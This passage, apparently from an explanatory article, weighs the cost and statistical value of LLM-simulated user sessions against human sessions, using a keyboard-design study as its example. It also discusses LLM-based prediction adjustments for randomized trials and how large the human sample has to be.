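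Simulated sessions also cost money. At SimulatorArena's prices, the 10,200 simulated sessions in the example would cost $1,020. The same money would buy about 157 human sessions, while the weighted correction adds the equivalent of only 106. Reducing the large set to 1,000 tasks would cut the cost to $120 and still add the equivalent of about 84 human sessions. With a gain of 3%, the correction would add the equivalent of six human sessions, worth $39, so the company would do better to spend the money on more human sessions.

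The keyboard company also wants to compare two designs, and a correction that improves an average may do little for a comparison. In Wei and Zhu's results, the gains were usually smaller for differences between groups than for averages. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a related method for randomized experiments. An LLM predicts each person's result from information collected beforehand, and the analysis adjusts for chance differences between the groups in these predictions. If people who like suggestions happened to get the phrase keyboard more often, the adjustment would remove some of the advantage this gave it. The adjustment would help less if everyone tried both keyboards, since each person's general liking for suggestions would then mostly cancel out.

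The human sample also has to be large enough to estimate the simulation's error reliably. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who has collected that many human responses might be just as happy using only those.
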